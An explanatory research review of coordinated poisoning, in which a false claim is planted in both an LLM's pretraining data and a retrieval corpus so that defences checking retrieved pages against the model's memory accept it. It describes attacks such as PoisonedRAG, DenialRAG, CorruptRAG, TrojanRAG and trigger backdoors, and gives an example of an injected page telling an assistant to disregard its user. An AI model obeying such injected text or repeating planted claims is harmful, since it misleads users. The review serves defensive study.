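# Coordinated Poisoning of Training Data and Retrieval: When a Model's Own Knowledge Confirms a Planted Claim

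## What a model learns in training and what it looks up

Coordinated poisoning is an attack on systems that answer questions using a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker plants the same false claim in the text the model learns from and in the documents the system looks up when a user asks a question. Some defences check a looked-up document against what the model can state without looking anything up. If the attacker has reached both the training text and the documents, the false claim passes this check.

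Someone can attempt coordinated poisoning without breaking into a computer, because a model's training text comes largely from the open web, where anyone can publish, and the documents it looks up often do too. Whether the attempt would work depends on how the model acquires its knowledge and how it treats a document that agrees or disagrees with that knowledge.

### Training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, or weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or fragment of one, in an enormous body of text. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the amount of text makes it virtually impossible to check each document.

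Few developers publish what they train on. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how one family of models was made from beginning to end. The team collected over 9 trillion tokens of source text, about 8 trillion of them from web pages, and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. They used software to sort the web pages by topic and score them for quality, then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. After pretraining came a shorter run on 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, which emphasized mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions.

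A pretrained model continues text but is hard to use as an assistant, so developers post-train it. The Olmo 3 assistants went through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Companies often inspect and curate their post-training data by hand, as Zhang and colleagues note, so an outsider can more easily plant something in the pretraining data.

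A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. For example, a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context*). The weights contain no readable list of such facts and no record of which page each one came from.

Models recall facts better when they are larger and when the facts occur more often in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues tested models on six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. In the Pythia family, the share of correct answers rose from 13 per cent in a model with 160 million parameters to 53 per cent in one with 12 billion. Because recall also depends on frequency, a model would presumably learn a falsehood the same way it learns a fact if a poisoner repeated it often enough in the training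 text.

Parametric knowledge also goes out of date. Olmo 3, a model family from late 2025, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. A model that finished training before the 2026 World Cup final will still name Argentina as the men's football champions, although Spain beat them.

### Looking things up

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model documents to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They call the model's weights the system's parametric memory and the document collection its non-parametric memory.

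To prepare the collection, they cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. An encoder, itself a neural network, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that allows a computer to measure how well two texts match. When a question came in, another encoder turned it into a vector of the same kind. The system searched for the passages whose vectors matched the question's best and kept the top five or ten. A language model then received the question together with the passages and wrote the answer. In symbols, for a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved passages *z*:

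*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The sum runs over the top passages. The factor *p*(*z* | *x*) increases with how well passage *z* matches question *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* when given both. A passage changes the answer only if both factors are large, so it must rank high and the model must take its answer from it.

Later systems generally put the top passages into the model's prompt together, and they may search a company's files or the live web, but the steps happen in much the same order. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: outside sources, indexing, search, prompt assembly, generation and the delivered response.

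An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how much the documents can affect the answers. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date in turn. With the copy from the right year, the system correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's copy, the figures fell to 12 and 4 per cent. They did not retrain the model between tests. RAG is attractive because changing the documents can update the answers without retraining, but this also lets an attacker who can change the documents alter the answers.

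The weights still contribute to the answers. On one standard set of questions, the same system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model doesn't reliably follow either. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to keep to the memorised answer more often. But changing only the wording of the question could shift the results by tens of percentage points, and a fluent passage that elaborated the false statement made every model more likely to accept it. Older results vary as widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers merely swapped a name in the passage, and models kept to their memorised answer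 47 per cent of the time. In the other, models followed a fluent contrary passage 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the passage. A well-written false page is therefore more useful to an attacker than a crude one.

### Claims, instructions and triggers

Corpus poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents where a retrieval system will fetch them. Pretraining poisoning means placing them where they will enter the text a model is first trained on. A false document in the retrieval corpus can affect any model that searches there, from the time the system indexes it until someone removes it from the index. A false document in the training text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and deleting the page after that does not change the model's weights.

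Corpus poisoning has to satisfy both factors in the formula above. *ToxicRAG* (2026) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the system retrieves the planted document and the model adopts its claim. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in their defence proposal *TRIS*, note that a few crafted passages can make a model give a false answer even when it has the correct one in its weights.

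The pretraining attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe works under tighter limits. This attacker can add documents up to a fixed share of the training text, 0.1 per cent in most of their experiments, or a billion tokens in every trillion. The attacker cannot choose when those documents appear in training, does not know the model's design, and cannot influence post-training.

Researchers tend to study training-data poisoning and retrieval poisoning separately, which leaves out coordinated attacks that combine them. Bin Munir and colleagues exclude training-set poisoning from the attacks they defend against, and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks confined to the model's parameters from their survey.

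Prompt injection can arrive by the same route as poisoning, but it plants an instruction rather than a false claim. An injected web page about rivers might tell any AI assistant to disregard its user and recommend a certain travel agency, while a poisoned page would give the wrong river as the longer of two. Some attacks combine the two by hiding commands inside poisoned documents. The distinction still matters for defence, because a command to an AI system looks out of place in an encyclopaedia article and a false claim about a river does not. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected prompts does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

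A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger phrase is present. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant three backdoors, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with harmful requests. Their fourth attack, belief manipulation, had no trigger and aimed to tilt the model's answer to a comparison for every user who asked. "Belief" is shorthand here, and they count the attack as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to a response that favours the attacker's answer than to one that favours the alternative.

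Coordinated poisoning requires a planted belief rather than a backdoor, because the defence it targets asks the model an ordinary question. A falsehood that appeared only after a secret trigger phrase would not affect the result. A planted belief is also easier to detect, since anyone who asks the question and knows the answer can notice it, while ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger. Evidence about how easily attackers can plant backdoors should therefore be applied to coordinated poisoning only with caution.

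### The Yangtze and the Nile

Zhang and colleagues list the claim that the Yangtze River is longer than the Nile among the factual errors that belief manipulation could aim to produce. The claim is false by the usual figures, which are about 6,650 kilometres for the Nile and 6,300 for the Yangtze. Geographers disagree about river lengths, which depend on where the source and the mouth are placed, but the well-known dispute over the longest river is between the Nile and the Amazon. The claim is harmless and easy to check, but many claims of the same form would not be harmless, such as a claim that one medicine is safer than another.

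Suppose a user asks a RAG system which of the two rivers is longer, and any planting the attacker attempted has succeeded.

If the claim is only in the retrieval corpus, the search returns a page that gives the Yangtze as longer than the Nile. The model learned from ordinary text and would have answered "the Nile", so the user may get either answer. A prior-based check, a defence that accepts or rejects retrieved text according to its agreement with the model's parametric knowledge, can detect the disagreement and reject the page.

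If the planted claim is only in the training data, the model says "the Yangtze" when it answers without retrieval. With retrieval on, the system fetches unpoisoned pages that name the Nile, and these may correct the answer. A check that compares retrieved pages with the model's prior knowledge can do harm here, because the unpoisoned pages are the ones that contradict what the model learned.

When a false claim is planted in both the training data and a retrievable page, the model's weights agree with the page. Checking the page against what the model learned in training then finds nothing wrong, and the user gets a false answer that seems to have a source behind it. Honest pages may still turn up in the same search. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* separates conflict among retrieved passages from conflict between a passage and what the model learned in training. Coordinated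 poisoning makes the honest pages conflict with the model's training, but they still conflict with the planted page too, and a defence could detect that disagreement.

For the attack to go through, five links have to hold:

1. The planted text enters a finished training set, in spite of the filters that developers apply.
2. The model learns the claim from it, against whatever true text on the subject the training set also contains.
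3. The claim persists through post-training and is still there in the assistant that people use.
4. The retrieval system fetches a planted document when a user asks the question.
5. The defence relies on the model's parametric knowledge as its standard, and has no source of comparison that the attacker has left untouched.

If any of them fails, the coordinated attack fails, though a simpler attack may still be possible. For example, if the model never learns that the Yangtze is longer, the false page is still in the corpus, but the attack is now ordinary corpus poisoning and the check works against it.

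## How defences check retrieved text against the model's own knowledge

Few defences keep false documents out of a retrieval corpus. Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers that mainly study poisoning the corpus and only 4 that mainly study protecting it. A system that cannot keep false documents out has to catch them when a search returns them. Checking them against the model's parametric knowledge is convenient because the model is already running and can write something about most subjects.

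### The attack the checks are meant to stop

Researchers usually test these defences against PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants short passages that state the answer and repeat the question's wording so that the search returns them. The standard version uses five passages per question, but some researchers test it with one. Attack success is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer.

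*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often false passages override a model's correct answer. Yigit-Sert put 100 questions about common misconceptions to GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, and to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. When Yigit-Sert repeated those questions with three false passages attached, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 57 per cent of cases and Llama in 56 per cent.

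The false text caused only part of that loss. When given three passages from Wikipedia instead, the models still abandoned 38 and 42 per cent of their correct answers, perhaps because the automatic search also returned incomplete or irrelevant text. The false passages therefore added about 15 to 19 percentage points to the loss. A check that restored the model's original answer would have helped with both the false passages and the Wikipedia ones.

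### Comparing passages with what the model writes from memory

Astute RAG, which Wang, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the question and the retrieved passages and proceeds in three steps:

1. The model writes passages of its own on the question, using only its weights.
2. It labels each passage as retrieved or self-written, groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant material.
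3. It drafts an answer from each group and chooses the one it judges most reliable.

The model's own text is one source among several here, so a group of retrieved passages can outweigh it.

TrustRAG, which Zhou, Lee and colleagues published in 2025, relies more on the model's memory. It first clusters the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious clusters, since passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other. The model then generates text about the question from memory, removes passages that are irrelevant or conflict with that text, and answers using the text and the remaining passages. A single planted page has no near-copies to cluster with, so only the comparison with memory is likely to catch it.

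*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested both defences against PoisonedRAG with one planted document. It used 100 questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which draws on web pages. The model received five passages per question. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three collections.

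| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 63 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 51 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 47 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 40 | 42 |

TrustRAG made little difference on any model. Astute RAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but did almost nothing on DeepSeek-V4-flash. The age of the model doesn't explain this, because Astute RAG worked much better on GPT-4o-mini than on the newer GPT-5-mini. InstructRAG, a simpler defence that instructs the model to treat retrieved text sceptically, reduced attack success to 19 per cent on GPT-5-mini and 18 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-flash. Those models could evidently find the right answer, in their weights or in the honest passages, but often didn't give it when Astute RAG was used.

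The scoring may understate how well the defences worked, because Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the response contains the wrong answer, even if the response mentions that answer only to reject it. They also don't report accuracy with the defences in place, so it is unclear how many true passages the checks discarded.

Checking retrieved text against the model's memory can make a system much less accurate. In *CtrlRAG*, Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG's memory comparison without its clustering stage, using GPT-4o and 50 questions from MS MARCO. They planted five passages per question, enough to fill the context. The comparison cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 60 to 12 per cent, but the system's accuracy fell to 73 per cent. Filters for odd-looking or duplicate text left accuracy at 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the loss to time-sensitive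 and specialised questions, where the model's memory is unreliable. For example, a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final might reject a true report that Spain won.

The drop to 12 per cent is far better than any TrustRAG result in the table above, but the experiments differ in the model, the number of planted passages and the scoring. Sui and colleagues also had a language model judge whether a response really gave the false answer. Neither result shows how well TrustRAG performs in general.

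### Comparing two answers

A system can compare whole answers instead of judging passages one by one. Sui and colleagues developed a defence of this kind against their own attack, CtrlRAG. Many RAG systems show users which documents they used, and CtrlRAG relies on this feedback to reword planted passages until they rank higher. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of the MS MARCO questions with GPT-4o.

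They call the defence "dual parametric memory confrontation". The name is misleading, because only one of the two memories is parametric. "Dual" refers to the model's weights on one side and the retrieved documents on the other. There is no second model to give an independent opinion. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers from memory in under 50 words, or says that it doesn't know.
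2. The RAG system answers the same question from the retrieved documents.
3. The model compares the two answers. If they agree, the system returns that answer.
4. If they disagree, the system retrieves more documents and tries again.
5. After a set number of rounds without agreement, it returns the answer based on the documents.

This defence dilutes planted passages without discarding any. An attacker who has planted five passages can fill a context of five but at most half of a context of ten. Always retrieving ten passages reduced CtrlRAG's success rate from 90 to 40 per cent. Retrieving more only after a disagreement reduced it to 12 or 14 per cent (the paper gives both figures), and accuracy was 95.5 per cent. Against PoisonedRAG, attack success fell from 60 to 12 per cent and accuracy was 93 per cent.

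The better accuracy makes sense because the model no longer rejects pages based on its memory. If a document reports an event from after training, the disagreement triggers a wider search, and the model still bases its final answer on the documents. But diluting the planted passages works only if the wider search finds enough unpoisoned pages. An attacker who could plant many more passages might fill the larger context too.

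*PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), designed mainly to save computation, compares two of the model's answers before deciding whether to search. The model answers the question directly, then writes a background passage and answers again with that passage in view. If the two answers agree, the system returns the answer without retrieving anything.

If they disagree, the system searches twice, once with the question and once with the self-written passage. It then scores each document *d* by how closely it matches both:

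*s*(*d*) = cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ is the angle between the document's vector and the question's, and *θ*₂ is the angle between the document's vector and that of the passage the model wrote from memory. A smaller angle means a closer match. The system keeps only the three highest-scoring documents, so the passage also influences which documents the model reads.

Chen and colleagues tested PAIRS on six question sets with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. PAIRS skipped retrieval for about a quarter of the questions and gave exactly the right answer 35.0 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for ordinary RAG. They did not test PAIRS against PoisonedRAG or any other attack. A planted page can't affect an answer if the system never retrieves it, but the two answers PAIRS compares come from the same weights. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, which is weaker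 evidence than agreement between separate sources.

### Training a model to fall back on its memory

The defences described so far add steps around an already trained model. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which changes the model itself through reinforcement learning. This training is meant to make the model use good passages but return to its own answer when a passage is misleading.

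For each training question, the model generates some answers from the question alone and others from the question with a passage attached. The training program rewards correct answers. It also takes the answers that the model gave from memory and calculates how probable the model would have made them with the passage in view. It then pools these with the passage-based answers and gives each remembered answer a score, called its advantage:

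*A* = (*R* − mean) / (standard deviation + *ε*)

*R* is the answer's reward, the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all rewards in the pool, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Because retrieved passages usually help, answers from memory would often get negative scores, and the model would learn to stop using its memory. To prevent this, the program multiplies the negative scores of answers from memory by a factor *β* between 0.01 and 1. In training on ConFiQA, a benchmark that includes deliberately false passages, *β* settled at 0.01 within eight steps. Wrong answers from memory then received almost no penalty, while correct ones were still rewarded.

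On the three parts of ConFiQA with false passages, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 8–13 per cent with ordinary RAG to 29–44 per cent. The gain was larger on questions the model could answer without a passage, where accuracy rose from 20–32 per cent to 66–90 per cent. With correct passages, the trained model scored 75–81 per cent, close to the 77–80 per cent of a model that received similar training without the memory component. The false passages were not PoisonedRAG passages, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the method would resist that attack.

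In the same experiments, Astute RAG did slightly worse than ordinary RAG on the false passages, where it scored 7 to 13 per cent. It also did worse with Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which it halved PoisonedRAG's success in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues. The results probably differ because the PoisonedRAG test left genuine passages in the context. Astute RAG may need some genuine text to group with the model's own, at least when the model is small.

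### Newer models without a check

Some models resist false passages without any added defence. In tests by Sui and colleagues, CtrlRAG succeeded against Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, on 48 per cent of questions from Natural Questions and 68 per cent from HotpotQA, compared with 76 and 80 per cent against GPT-4o. The other attacks they tried did no better against Claude. Claude sometimes answered correctly even when every passage in the context was false, which Sui and colleagues credit to its parametric knowledge. A model's memory is only useful as a defence on subjects it has learned well. On MS MARCO, where the test questions asked for factual data, often numbers, CtrlRAG succeeded against Claude 88 per cent of the time.

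The problem persists in later models. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that an attack using one PoisonedRAG document succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 46 per cent of questions in each of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on 30 per cent in MS MARCO. One document is a weaker attack than five, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Claude 3.5.

An attack called CorruptRAG did much better against GPT-5.5, succeeding 76, 91 and 69 per cent of the time on the same three collections. Its planted document presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as a recent update. A model that remembers the old answer cannot tell from its weights alone whether the answer has since changed, so its own knowledge is a poor basis for rejecting such a claim. *ToxicRAG* describes a related attack that invents events to explain the supposed change. It succeeded between 61 and 91 per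 cent of the time on four small models, although the experiments used only samples of the original collections and included no defences.

### Passages that argue with the model's memory

Earlier one-document attacks tended to avoid stating the correct answer, presumably because it might prompt the model to recall what it had learned. DenialRAG's planted passage instead states the correct answer, calls it a common mistake and invents a reason why people believed it. For example, a page about the Yangtze might say that most atlases list the Nile as longer, but that they rely on a faulty survey. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives it a reason to discount what it learned in training.

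Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with the one-document version of PoisonedRAG on eight models. On four smaller or cheaper models, DenialRAG succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time on average, and PoisonedRAG 54.7 per cent. On four models that they class as frontier models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the averages were 53.2 and 42.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that naming the correct answer may give a stronger model something definite to check against its own knowledge.

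They also tested which parts of the passage mattered by removing or changing them, using four of the models. Removing the denial lowered attack success by 17 percentage points on average, the largest drop of any change tested. Keeping the denial but not naming the correct answer also lowered attack success, from 79 to 71 per cent on Natural Questions.

The prior-based checks gave uneven protection. Astute RAG cut DenialRAG's average success from 69 to 8 per cent on GPT-5.2, but only from 90 to 79 per cent on Mistral-7B, and hardly changed it on DeepSeek-V4-flash. TrustRAG cut it from 69 to 41 per cent on GPT-5.2. Zhurekbay and colleagues argue that a filter based on conflict with memory may be insufficient when the planted passage explains the conflict away. Their results only partly support this. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, DenialRAG still succeeded 62 per cent of the time against TrustRAG,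 compared with 60 per cent for PoisonedRAG, which does not explain the conflict away. But DenialRAG's success rate was much higher without the filter, so TrustRAG reduced it more.

On GPT-5.2, Astute RAG held CorruptRAG's false updates to between 4 and 8 per cent, but the experiment did not test whether Astute RAG would accept a true update. A system that ignored every document and answered from memory could do well on a test of false updates while giving up the main benefit of retrieval.

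### What the checks assume about the weights

All of these defences assume that the attacker has not altered the model's weights. Zhurekbay and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that compromise the model generating the answer. Sui and colleagues allow their attacker to add and edit documents but not to influence training. They limit the number of search rounds because parametric knowledge can be unreliable, but they consider only unreliability on old or specialised subjects.

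The defences depend on this assumption to different degrees. TrustRAG's memory comparison requires the model to be right whenever it contradicts a page. Astute RAG can in principle favour the pages, but it still uses the same model to decide which source is more reliable. In PAIRS and in the defence by Sui and colleagues, agreement with the model's own answer ends the process without further search. Knowledgeable-R1 checks answers against a known correct one during training, but the model has no such reference once it is in use.

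None of the experiments described here used a model whose training data the researchers had poisoned. The closest results come from Knowledgeable-R1, which groups questions by whether the model's memory and the retrieved passage were each correct. On one part of ConFiQA, the trained model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly when only the passage was wrong, and 23 per cent when its memory was wrong as well. However, the errors in memory were ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge, and the model's wrong answer did not have to match the one in the passage, as it would if an attacker had planted the same claim in both the training data and the retrieved text.

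## Why the check fails when the claim is planted in both places

A prior-based check treats agreement between a retrieved page and the model's memory as a sign that the page is true. *Astute RAG* (2024) calls this "mutual confirmation". In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) reason that the model's memory reflects a consensus across its training data and can therefore be used to counter malicious documents.

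The developers' own tests of a two-stage defence suggest that a model's memory can give strong protection. One planted PoisonedRAG page succeeded on 68 per cent of HotpotQA questions against Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Clustering the retrieved pages lowered this to 54 per cent, and adding the stage that consults the model's memory lowered it to 13 per cent. Coordinated poisoning corrupts the memory that this second stage relies on.

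### When agreement counts as evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the value of agreement as evidence. Let "true" and "false" refer to the page's claim, and let "agree" mean that the model makes the same claim when it answers from memory:

P(true | agree) / P(false | agree) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(agree | true) / P(agree | false)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the model has agreed with it. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the model agrees with true claims than with false ones. If the ratio is 1, the model's agreement is not evidence for the claim.

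The ratio is high only if P(agree | false) is small. It is small when the page's errors and the model's errors are independent, because the model then agrees with a false page only if it happens to make the same mistake. Errors are never fully independent, since a popular misconception can appear in both training text and search results. An attacker who plants the same claim in both places creates this dependence deliberately.

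Consider a page that gives the Yangtze as longer than the Nile. All the numbers in this example are invented. The defence starts with even odds, and the model agrees with a true claim of this kind 80 per cent of the time. If its weights are clean, it agrees with a false one 5 per cent of the time. If its weights carry the planted claim, it agrees 90 per cent of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the weights carry the page's claim, given that the claim is false. Then:

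P(agree | false) = (1 − *q*) × 0.05 + *q* × 0.9

| *q* | P(agree \| false) | Odds that the claim is true, after agreement | Justified belief |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.05 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 5.9 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.305 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the weights are poisoned cuts the odds that the page's claim is true by almost two-thirds. When *q* is above about 0.88, agreement counts slightly against the page, because in this example a poisoned model repeats the planted claim more reliably than an ordinary model states a true one.

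Even if an attacker can poison only a tiny share of what a model knows, *q* may not be tiny, because it concerns one particular claim and applies only when the page making that claim is false. If someone planted the page, they may well have tried to plant the claim in the training data too. The chance of poisoned weights is therefore higher for a claim on a planted page than for a randomly chosen fact.

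### How the check discards the correction

Suppose the search also returns an honest page that gives the Nile as longer, and the poisoned model contradicts it. A defence that assumes clean weights expects the model to disagree with 20 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones. From even odds, it gives the honest page a 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95), or 17 per cent, chance of being true. It gives the planted page 94 per cent. (The figures don't add up to 100 because the defence scores each page separately.)

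With clean weights, the accurate page would typically have scored 94 per cent and the planted one 17 per cent. Poisoning the weights swaps the scores, so the defence keeps the planted page and discards the one that could have corrected it. Without any defence, the model would at least have received both pages.

A defence that accounted for the poisoned weights would not raise or lower either page's score by much. If the poisoned model contradicts the honest page 90 per cent of the time, the page's score is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or 49 per cent, close to the planted page's 47 per cent. The defence would then need other evidence to choose between them.

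Even with clean weights, rejecting every contradicted page discards many true pages for each false one when false pages are rare. If one page in 100 is false, the defence discards about 21 true pages for every false one at the same invented rates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their detector, TRACE, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, and recommend it only for initial screening.

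Unlike a prior-based check, TRACE treats agreement as grounds for suspicion. It flags words that strongly influence the model and recur across several retrieved documents as signs of a coordinated attack. It raised a false alarm 13 per cent of the time on ordinary honest documents, and 39 per cent of the time on 17 sets of honest documents chosen because they supported the same correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that TRACE cannot determine whether a consensus is true. Sources can agree because they are all accurate or because one attacker wrote them.

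### Four combinations of weights and page

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, sort questions by whether the model's knowledge and the retrieved text are each right or wrong, and give the ideal response for each combination. The table compares these responses with a strict check that rejects any page the model contradicts. It splits the case where both are wrong by whether the model and the text make the same false claim.

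| Weights | Page | Strict check | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts the page | Use both |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the page | Trust the weights |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the page | Trust the page |
| Wrong | Wrong, different claim | Rejects the page and gives the model's own wrong answer | Decline to answer |
| Wrong | Wrong, same claim | Accepts the page | Decline to answer |

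The check shows only whether the page and the model agree. They agree when both are right, but also when both repeat the planted claim. A conflict doesn't show which one is wrong, and the strict check always treats the page as the one in error.

Real systems are less strict. For instance, *Astute RAG*'s method can choose the retrieved pages' answer over the model's own. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the factors in the model's final choice: source type, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence. Planting a claim in both places gives it confirmation across sources, and may also increase its frequency and the model's confidence in it.

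This flexibility also means Astute RAG doesn't always protect a correct memory. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, Qwen2.5-7B with Astute RAG received false passages on questions it had answered correctly without any passage. It was then right only 19 to 31 per cent of the time.

Knowledgeable-R1 came closer to the ideal, often answering correctly when either its memory or the passage was wrong, but rarely when both were. On the single-step questions in ConFiQA, its accuracy was 98 per cent when both were right, 66 per cent when only memory was right, 73 per cent when only the passage was right and 12 per cent when both were wrong.

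Dai and colleagues built a system, BRIDGE, to handle all the combinations, including those where it should decline to answer. BRIDGE gathers text from the model's memory and from retrieval, then scores how well the texts match. If two of the scores, *S*₁ and *S*₄, average more than one half, it treats the sources as consistent and uses both. A claim planted in both places would probably pass this test, so BRIDGE would answer when it should decline.

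Poisoned weights could also reduce the amount of unpoisoned text that BRIDGE finds. Before searching, BRIDGE estimates how much to rely on memory and how much on retrieval, and divides its queries accordingly. Its training examples favour memory for questions whose answers don't change over time, such as which of two rivers is longer. A system like this would search least for long-settled facts, where a poisoned memory might look most trustworthy.

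The researchers' test data include questions on which both the model's knowledge and the retrieved documents fail. They created these questions by combining outdated or missing model knowledge with altered documents, but they did not require both sources to give the same wrong answer. When the model has no knowledge of a subject, it has no false memory that could confirm the altered document.

### Weakening a true memory

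An attacker may only need to make the model less confident in the truth during training, because a retrieved page containing the planted claim can then lead the model to accept it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 95 per cent probability to the Nile being longer than the Yangtze, or odds of 19 to 1. If a well-written false page then counts as 10-to-1 evidence for the Yangtze, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, still in the Nile's favour. If poisoned training text had lowered the initial probability to 80 per cent, or 4 to 1, the same page would shift the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of the Yangtze. Someone who tested the poisoned model without retrieval would still get the correct answer and might conclude that the poisoning had failed.

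Lower confidence could weaken the check as well. *Astute RAG* lets the model write fewer passages from memory, or none, when it has little information about a subject, and more when it finds several possible answers. A model with less confidence about the rivers might therefore write nothing that contradicts the planted page, or write one passage for each river. A filter that removes only contradicted pages would then be less likely to remove the false one.

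This argument is based on how the systems work rather than on a direct test. In Yigit-Sert's tests, GPT-4o abandoned 38 per cent of its correct answers when all three passages came from Wikipedia, 42 per cent when one was false and 46 per cent when two were. But Yigit-Sert did not vary the model's initial confidence, so these results don't show how much a small loss of confidence would help an attacker.

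### What researchers have tested

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that plants the same claim in a model's pretraining data and its retrieval corpus, then tests a prior-based check, though one may exist because the literature is large and grows quickly. For now, the case that coordinated poisoning defeats these checks rests on the probability argument and on separate evidence about each step of the attack.

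*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related attack that combines tampering during training with planted documents. The attacker trains a retriever, the component that searches for documents, to match questions containing a trigger with the attacker's passages. The attacker then publishes the retriever and a document collection together as a ready-made tool. The trigger can be a rare string of letters or an ordinary phrase, such as "Can you tell me?", that a user might happen to type.

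When questions from Natural Questions contained a trigger, Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the attacker's exact answer 89 to 90 per cent of the time with the tampered retriever, compared with 5 per cent with an untampered one. It answered ordinary questions about as well as before, so a user who tried out the tool would have little reason to suspect it.

TrojanRAG, by Cheng and colleagues, leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. It makes the system far more likely to retrieve a planted page, but the model's memory can still contradict that page. The attacker also has to persuade someone to install a tampered retriever, which isn't necessary for an attack that only involves publishing web pages. *Joint-GCG* (2025) likewise treats TrojanRAG as a different kind of threat that needs greater access.

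### An experiment that could settle the question

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, provide much of the design for a direct test. They record four answers to every question, using clean or poisoned retrieval with the defence on or off. If *r* is the share of answers that give the attacker's claim, they calculate:

*N* = *r*(poisoned, defence off) − *r*(poisoned, defence on)

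*H* = *r*(clean, defence on) − *r*(clean, defence off)

*N* is the net protection the defence gives under attack. *H* is the harm it does when the retrieved pages are clean, which is where a poisoned model would reject honest pages. A direct test would add clean or poisoned weights as a third variable, making eight conditions in all:

1. Train two copies of a small model on the same text, adding harmless false claims to the pretraining data of one copy. Give both the same post-training.
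2. Ask both copies about the claims without retrieval, to measure how often each repeats them and how confident it is in the true answers.
3. Run the four retrieval and defence conditions on both copies, keeping honest pages in the corpus throughout.
4. Repeat the poisoned retrieval with pages that make a different false claim from the one in the training data.

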